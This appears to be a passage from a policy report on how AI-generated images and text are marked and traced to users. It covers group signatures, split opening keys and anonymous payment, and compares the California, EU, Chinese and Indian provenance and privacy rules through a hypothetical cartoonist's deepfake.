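The proof in step 3 prevents a dishonest photographer from encrypting a colleague's number or a meaningless one. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) includes this in its formal requirement of traceability, which says that nobody should be able to make a valid signature that the opener can't trace. Ring signatures are similar but have no opener, so they would protect both the photographer and the member who signed the fake from a court order.

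In an ordinary group signature scheme, the opener can identify any member at any time. In *Fully Distributed Group Signatures*, Gennaro, Goldfeder and Ithurburn object to this power and to a central issuer's ability to hand out fake credentials that can't be traced to anyone. They propose removing the single manager.

A simple way to split the opener's power is to divide the decryption key. Suppose the key is a secret number s. A setup program picks a random number a and gives party number i the share

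sᵢ = s + a × i

If s is 7 and a is 3, the agency gets 10, a journalists' union gets 13, and a retired judge gets 16. Any two of them can recover the key. The agency and the union, for example, can calculate 2 × 10 − 13 = 7. One share is useless alone, because every possible s fits it with some value of a. Real systems do the same with very large numbers and remainders. The parties don't need to show each other their shares. Each uses its share to partly decrypt the member number, and a program combines the results.

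Suppose three parties each hold a share of the key, any two shares can open the records, and each party has a 5% chance of leaking its share over ten years, independently of the others. The chance that at least two shares leak, exposing everybody, is about 0.7%, compared with 5% if a single party held the whole key. Requiring all three shares would lower the risk to about 1 in 8,000, but losing one share would then make it impossible to identify anyone.

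The parties might not be independent, though. If all three live in the same country, one court can order them all to cooperate, and splitting the key achieves very little. If they live in three different countries, a hostile government can compel only one of them, but an honest court trying to help a victim would face the same limit.

### Split opening for AI accounts

An AI provider could apply the same idea to its logs. Beside each output, it could store the customer's account number, encrypted under a key that three outside parties share. An employee or a thief who searched the database for the cartoonist's drawing would find it but not her name. If the pupil complained, two of the three parties could check the picture and decrypt the account number stored with it.

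The weak point is that the provider knows who is logged in when the model generates the picture, so customers would have to trust it not to keep a second, ordinary log. To remove the need for that trust, the provider would have to serve people without knowing who they are. Crapis and Buterin propose anonymous payment for language models in *ZK API Usage Credits*, a post on an Ethereum research forum. A user would deposit money in advance and then spend it on requests that aren't tied to her identity. If each request also carried a group signature, the three parties could still identify someone who made an abusive picture.

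Anonymous payment may hide less than it seems to. In a reply to that post, omarespejel, a former machine learning engineer at Hugging Face, notes that the length of each answer and the time the model took to start are still visible to the server. Over many requests, a program could use such details to group requests from the same person. The prompts themselves may also identify her, without any key holder having to agree. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent identify users of the forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous posts, with few mistakes.

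### Who decides what counts as abuse

Some rules are precise enough to enforce mathematically. In one kind of electronic cash, each payment reveals one point on a secret line that encodes the payer's identity. One point reveals nothing about who the payer is, but if she spends the same coin twice, the shop's bank has two points and can work out the line and her name. Nobody has to judge whether a payer cheated, and a payer who spends each coin only once cannot be identified.

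No such rule exists for a sexual deepfake or a fake news photo. To decide whether to open a signature, someone has to look at the picture, find out whether the woman in it consented, and perhaps consider whether it is satire. The cryptography can require two people to agree before opening a signature, but it cannot stop them from agreeing to expose a reporter who embarrassed them. The opener's proof shows that they named the right person, but it doesn't show whether they had a good reason to.

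Opening a group signature to identify the photographer leaves no trace on the picture, so the photographer wouldn't know it had happened. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids notice or there are exceptional circumstances such as an emergency. The three key holders could adopt a similar rule and publish a running count of openings. Photographers who saw a sudden rise would at least know that something had changed.

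The damage from opening one signature depends on whether the signatures are linkable. Linkable group signatures let anyone see that the same unnamed member made several files, which helps a service spot repeated misuse. But if the cartoonist used them for her fifty drawings, opening the signature on one would reveal that she made them all. Unlinkable signatures would limit the disclosure to a single drawing.

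The growth of geofence warrants suggests that police tend to find more uses for a power to identify people once they know it works. Written policies can slow this down, but Google remained able to answer the requests until it no longer had the data in a usable form. The key holders could similarly give up their ability to identify people by using a new opening key every month and destroying each one after a year. The pupil would have a year to report the picture, and after that nobody could open the signature, even under a court order. This would work only if the holders destroyed their shares, because with a two-of-three split, two holders who secretly kept theirs could still open every signature.

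## What the law requires to be recorded, disclosed and withheld

Until recently, providers could mostly decide whether to mark their output, what the mark contained, and how long to keep records linking the output to an account. Laws in California, the EU, China and India now settle some of these choices, and they differ most on whether a provider must know who its users are.

Suppose the cartoonist uses a commercial image generator to make a realistic picture of a minister asleep at a state funeral and posts it under a pseudonym. This example uses a realistic picture rather than one of her drawings because India's rules don't cover pictures that are obviously drawings.

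### California's two kinds of provenance data

California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the Business and Professions Code, originally divided the information in a file into two kinds. "System provenance data" is information about the content's authenticity, or about the type of device or service that made it, that nobody could reasonably associate with a particular user. "Personal provenance data" is personal information, or unique details of a device, system or service that someone could reasonably associate with a particular user. In the cartoonist's picture, the model's name would be system data and her name would be personal data, as a camera's serial number usually would be.

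The Act required every large provider to offer a free public tool that checked whether the provider's own system had made or altered a file. The tool had to output any system data it found, but no personal data. The provider couldn't keep personal provenance data from submitted files, or keep the files themselves longer than necessary. The news site TechInformed says companies that generate text fall under the Act, but its duties apply only to images, video and audio. So California doesn't require a mark in the councillor's posts.

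The ban on showing personal data applies only to the provider's tool, not to other programs that read the metadata.

### The identifier in every file

The Act also requires a hidden disclosure in each file. It must give, directly or through a link to a permanent web page, the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and "a unique identifier". The Act doesn't define the identifier or specify whether it must be unique to the file, the system or the user.

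A provider could comply by giving each picture a random number and never recording who requested it. It could also comply while storing each number next to the requester's account. The number would then mean nothing to anyone else who found the cartoonist's picture, but the provider could use it to look up her account. The Act neither requires nor forbids storing this link. Its retention limits cover the checking tool and the files people submit to it, not the records a provider makes when it generates a picture.

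Even without the table, the provider could compare the time in the disclosure with its request log. A provider that generates 50 million pictures a day makes about 580 each second, so the time would narrow the search to at most about 580 accounts. The model version would narrow it further.

The Act also doesn't make clear which of its two categories the identifier belongs in. If the provider keeps a table of accounts, it can arguably associate the identifier with a user, so the public tool would have had to withhold an identifier that the Act requires the provider to embed. If the provider keeps no table, the identifier looks like system data, which the tool has to show. The definitions don't specify who must be able to associate the data with a user.

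Allowing a link could expose the person who checks the picture. If every picture has its own web page, the provider can log who opens each page, just as the ministry could log the reporter's request for a remote manifest.

### AB 853 and SB 1000

California has amended the Act twice. AB 853, from October 2025, postponed its start to 2 August 2026 and excluded "information contained within a digital signature" from personal provenance data. It also defined a digital signature as a method that identifies "the user or entity" vouching for the signed information. A detector could therefore have displayed a signer's name if the name was inside the signature.

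This exception was in operation for less than two months. SB 1000, which took effect when the governor signed it on 30 September 2026, deleted the term "personal provenance data" and the exception with it. According to the bill text published by the news organization CalMatters (2026), the law now forbids the tool to output "personal information" unless the person concerned expressly consents. Before consenting, that person must see a notice that information embedded in an exported file becomes part of their "permanent digital footprint", which nobody can retract from copies already in circulation. Such a warning could have helped the filmmaker whose software added her name by default, but the rule applies to AI providers and not to ordinary editing software.

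The change may also have removed protection for people outside California. SB 1000 takes its definition of personal information from the state's consumer privacy law, which protects California residents. The old definition covered device details that could be associated with any user, wherever they lived. Read literally, the new ban might let a detector display details about a photographer in another country, though few providers would sort files by where their makers live.

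The law firm Morrison Foerster concludes in *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) that SB 1000 broadened the limits on handling personal information from the tool, which now also cover using, selling and sharing it. But the new text no longer contains the separate rule against keeping submitted files longer than necessary. The limits on personal information should still cover a video of a ministry meeting, because it shows people's faces, but they might not cover a photographed page of budget figures.

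SB 1000 kept the unique identifier and extended the Act to providers of any size. It also prohibits them from requiring users of their AI systems to provide, as a condition of access, personal information "beyond what is strictly necessary to comply with this chapter". A provider can comply with the Act without knowing anything about an ordinary user, so on a literal reading it couldn't require a phone number or even an e-mail address. Courts may read the clause more narrowly, since a paid service needs some way to collect money. If they don't, both the cartoonist and the classmate who made the fake picture of the pupil could use any such service anonymously.

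Information that looks like system data can still reveal something personal. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), quotes a warning from Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, that labeling AI audio may disclose the disabilities of people who use AI voices in place of their own because of conditions such as ALS. The bill exempts assistive systems until 2029. After that, their hidden disclosures must state whether the system is designed primarily as assistive technology. This would help listeners distinguish a disabled speaker from a deepfake, but anyone who checks a recording of a named speaker could learn that the speaker probably has a disability.

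From January 2027, AB 853 requires large online platforms to let users inspect system provenance data. It also bars them from knowingly stripping that data or any digital signature that follows a widely adopted standard. A CAWG identity assertion has its own signature, so this ban arguably covers it. If it does, a platform that receives the filmmaker's clip may have to preserve the part of the manifest that names her.

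From 2028, California will require manufacturers of new camera models to embed their own name, the device's name and version, and the time in pictures by default, and to give users a choice about the disclosure. The law doesn't require a serial number, location or unique identifier, so cameras will have to record less identifying information than image generators. A manufacturer could still expose a photographer by signing every picture from one camera with the same certificate.

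*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces a new law that bans deleting digital watermarks, but doesn't specify whom the ban applies to. If it applies to creators, the cartoonist may not be allowed to remove the watermark from her own picture.

### Article 50(2) and the EU's Code of Practice

The EU requires less information in the file. Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, providers must mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable format and make them detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't mention a timestamp, a model version or an identifier.

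Most of the detail is in a voluntary code for providers, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. A company that doesn't sign has to convince the authorities that its own measures are adequate.

Signatories generally have to use both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and very short text needs neither. The Code encourages providers to add the company's name, the AI system's name and the time of creation, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information. If such information is strictly necessary, or the user asks for it, the Code recommends storing it separately from the AI label. IPTC (2026) interprets the Code as encouraging a separate CAWG assertion for additional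 metadata. The filmmaker could then redact her name without affecting the AI label.

The Code lets providers log or fingerprint their output to help with detection, but doesn't require it. The records must be limited to outputs, and the Code expressly doesn't commit anyone to keeping prompts. A provider must also give users control over what it logs and how long it keeps the logs. This control would protect the cartoonist, but the pupil's harasser would have it too. This part of the Code covers only logging for detection, so a provider may still have other records, such as those it keeps to investigate abuse.

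### Checking a file under the Code

Providers must let the public check, for free, any of their content that the public may see. The Code makes an exception for watermarks in plain text because they are less reliable. Until better methods exist, providers may restrict those checks to verified experts with a legitimate need, including the police and the other public-interest groups that can apply for Claude's text detector. Being the councillor's opponent wouldn't be enough to qualify. The police would qualify, and the Code gives them unlimited free checks, so it doesn't prevent them from scanning everything she has published.

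The reporter with the leaked video gets better protection. The detection service must delete her file as soon as the check ends, though it may keep minimal traffic logs for a limited time to prevent abuse. Detection must also work on files with small local changes. Bontcheva and colleagues give the example of a user who blurs faces before submitting a file, so the reporter could hide the officials' faces from the provider and still get a result. The Code also encourages providers to accept a derivative that doesn't reveal the file's meaning.

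She can also request a digitally signed result with a hash of the file and the time of the check. The result would help her show an editor that she had verified the video, but anyone who seized her laptop could use it to work out when she had the file.

California requires a detector to withhold personal information unless the person it concerns consents, while the EU Code requires a detector to include any additional information available in the watermark or metadata. The EU clause makes no exception for a user's name or account number, although the Code separately requires detection to comply with EU data protection law. A company that wants one detector for both markets would be safer following California's rule on personal information.

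The Code's plan for making different watermark detectors work together could expose people in new ways. Signatories must adopt at least one solution by 2 February 2027. One option is a common interface that routes a query to the relevant detectors. If the interface has to try several providers, it exposes the reporter to each of them, as a search of several manifest repositories would. Another option is a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use. A signpost avoids unnecessary queries, but one in the councillor's posts could let her opponent learn which AI company she uses without access to the restricted detector.

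New AI systems have had to comply with Article 50(2) since 2 August 2026. The law firm Cobalt explains that systems already on the market had until 2 December, and that content in circulation before August doesn't need a mark. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the extra four months came from a regulation the EU published on 24 July.

The effects reach beyond Europe because Anthropic applies its marks worldwide. It has also added them to many older Claude models. Six of those may not mark text reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how the model chooses words.

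### When a number counts as personal data

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, shows that the AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, with a few exceptions. A provider might go beyond what Article 50(2) requires by giving the cartoonist's picture a number that only the provider can match to her account. Whether the GDPR covers that number depends partly on who holds it.

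Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to someone whom the holder or another party can identify by means they are reasonably likely to use. The provider has the matching table, so the number is clearly personal data for the provider. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice help determine whether it is personal data for anyone else.

*Breyer* (2016) concerned German government websites that stored visitors' IP addresses. The website operators didn't have the visitors' names, but the visitors' internet providers did. The Court held that an IP address is personal data for a website operator that has legal means of identifying the visitor with the provider's help.

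A 2025 judgment involved the Single Resolution Board, an EU authority that deals with failing banks. The board had collected comments from people affected by a bank's collapse and sent them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Only the board could match the codes to people. The Court held that such data isn't automatically personal data for everyone who receives it. But the board's duty to tell people about recipients depended on whether the board itself could identify those people, and it could.

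A newspaper that finds the cartoonist's number in a file but cannot legally get the table is in much the same position as a recipient that can't match the codes. The number may not be personal data for the newspaper, but it probably is for police who can obtain the table with an order. If the number stayed the same in all her pictures, it could be personal data for almost everyone, because it would link her unsigned pictures to any she had signed with her name.

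The provider also has to justify keeping the table. It couldn't easily argue that Article 50(2) obliges it to, since the article doesn't require a user number. It could claim a legitimate interest in tracing abuse, an interest the pupil would share. It would have to weigh that interest against the privacy of its other users, keep only the data it needs, and delete the table once it no longer needed it. If the cartoonist asked for a copy of her personal data, the provider would normally have to include the match between her account and the picture.

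### China's content numbers and real names

China requires AI-generated files to carry a content number, and a separate rule requires the users who generate them to be verified. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025, which took effect that September. Providers must add a hidden label to the file's metadata that mainly consists of a statement that AI generated the content, the provider's name or code, and the content number. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. They cover text, pictures, sound and video, and in many cases also require a label that people can see or hear.

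A mandatory national standard specifies a metadata field called "AIGC". The field has space for the provider and its content number, and for the platform that later distributes the file and that platform's own number. When someone uploads a picture, the platform checks the metadata for a label. If it finds one, it tells viewers that AI made the picture and adds its own details.

If the cartoonist generated and posted her picture in China, the provider's number in the file could therefore lead investigators to records of the account that made the picture, and the platform's number to records of the account that posted it. If she had run a model on her own computer and the picture had no provider number, investigators could still use the platform's number, but only to identify whoever uploaded that copy.

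Neither number has to contain her name, and a bystander who reads the metadata couldn't look her up. But China's rules on "deep synthesis" services, in force since January 2023, require providers to verify users' real identities, for example with a phone number or identity card number, so a throwaway e-mail address isn't enough.

The labelling measures also let a provider supply output without a visible label to users who want it, such as a film studio that may not want a caption across every frame. The provider's user agreement must make clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content, and the provider must keep logs for at least six months, including information about who received the content. The exception covers only the visible label, so the content should still carry the hidden label with the content number.

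The measures don't require providers to offer a public detection tool, so unlike California's law, they don't limit what such a tool may show or keep. Anyone with suitable software can read the metadata. The measures prohibit maliciously deleting or altering labels, but they don't give someone like the cartoonist the right to a version without the number.

### India's permanent identifier

India's IT ministry amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. The rules now cover "synthetically generated information", which means artificially created or altered audio and visual content that depicts people or events and would probably pass for real. Routine editing, such as colour correction, is exempt.

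A service that lets people create such content must label it prominently. Where technically feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, including a unique identifier. This identifier is meant to identify the intermediary's "computer resource" that made or altered the content. The rules don't require a user's name or account number.

A provider could read this as permission to use one identifier for each AI system. Every customer's pictures would then contain the same value, which couldn't link the cartoonist's pictures to each other. The provider could instead give each picture its own number and keep a table of accounts, as in California. The rules don't rule out either reading. They forbid the service to let anyone remove or suppress the label, metadata or identifier, so the cartoonist couldn't use the service's own tools to redact them.

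Large social media platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label the upload if it is synthetic. As in China, the rules don't create a public detector or restrict what a detector may reveal.

Older parts of the same rules require an intermediary to keep a user's registration details for 180 days after she closes her account. When an authorized government agency sends a written order for information, the intermediary must provide it within 72 hours. The permitted purposes include verifying someone's identity and investigating offences.

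The 2026 amendment makes identifying users easier for private complainants too. Services must warn users that if they break the rules on synthetic content, the service may, in accordance with the law, disclose their identity to a complainant who is a victim or acts for one. This could help the pupil, who can't use OpenAI's policy for government requests to get a name. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objects that platforms could make these disclosures without judicial oversight.

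The phrase "in accordance with the law" may require a court order in many cases. If it doesn't, the minister could complain that the cartoonist's picture deceptively portrays him, and a company would have to decide whether the picture is satire before deciding whether to name her. The rules also require platforms to act on some complaints within hours, which leaves them little time to judge whether something is satire.

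### One picture under four laws

This table compares the main duties. The EU column describes a company that has signed the Code.

| | California | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in the file | Provider, system version, time and unique identifier | Machine-readable AI mark | AI label, provider and content number | Visible label and, where feasible, metadata with a unique identifier |
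| Can it lead to a user? | Yes, if the provider matches the identifier to an account | Not from the required mark alone | Yes, through the provider's records | Yes, if the provider matches the identifier to an account |
| What a detector may output | System data, but personal information only with consent | AI result and any extra information, subject to data protection law | No specific rule for a public detector | No specific rule for a public detector |
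| What companies must keep or delete | Keep no personal information from checks beyond what is strictly necessary | Delete submitted files immediately | Keep recipient logs for six months if output has no visible label | Keep registration details for 180 days after an account closes |
| Who can check | Anyone | Anyone for pictures, but sometimes only experts for text | Platforms must check, and others can read the metadata | Large platforms must check, and others can read any open metadata |

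Suppose the cartoonist posts her picture of the sleeping minister under each law. She uses a throwaway email address wherever she can, adds no name to the file, and chooses a provider that keeps a table linking pictures to accounts.

| Who wants to identify her? | California | EU | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who reads the metadata | No | No | No | No |
| The provider | Account only | Account only | Verified person | Account only |
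| The platform where she posts it | Account only | Account only | Verified person | Account only |
| Police with a valid order | Whatever the companies hold | Whatever the companies hold | Verified person | Whatever the companies hold, within 72 hours |
| The minister, as a private complainant | Usually through a court | Usually through a court | Usually through the authorities | Possibly through a complaint to the service |

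"Account only" may still be enough for police to find her through the account's IP addresses, payment details or other posts. OpenAI receives a growing number of government requests for such records. In China, finding her would take fewer steps because the account is already linked to a verified identity.

None of the four laws requires her name in the picture itself, so WITNESS's warning about compulsory names in credentials goes beyond what they require. However, China's user verification and file numbering give the state much the same ability to identify her.

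If the provider had kept no table, the picture's identifier would be useless in California and India, and investigators would have to search other logs or ask the platform. An EU provider could have left the identifier out. In China, a provider without usable records would struggle to meet its duties, especially if she had asked for a version with no visible label.

The picture may also fall under several of these laws at once. The cartoonist could live in Italy, use a Californian generator and post on a platform that operates in India. The file would leave the generator with the identifier that California requires, and the GDPR could give her a right to see the record that connects that identifier to her account. The minister could still complain to the platform in India, which has its own record of who uploaded the picture.
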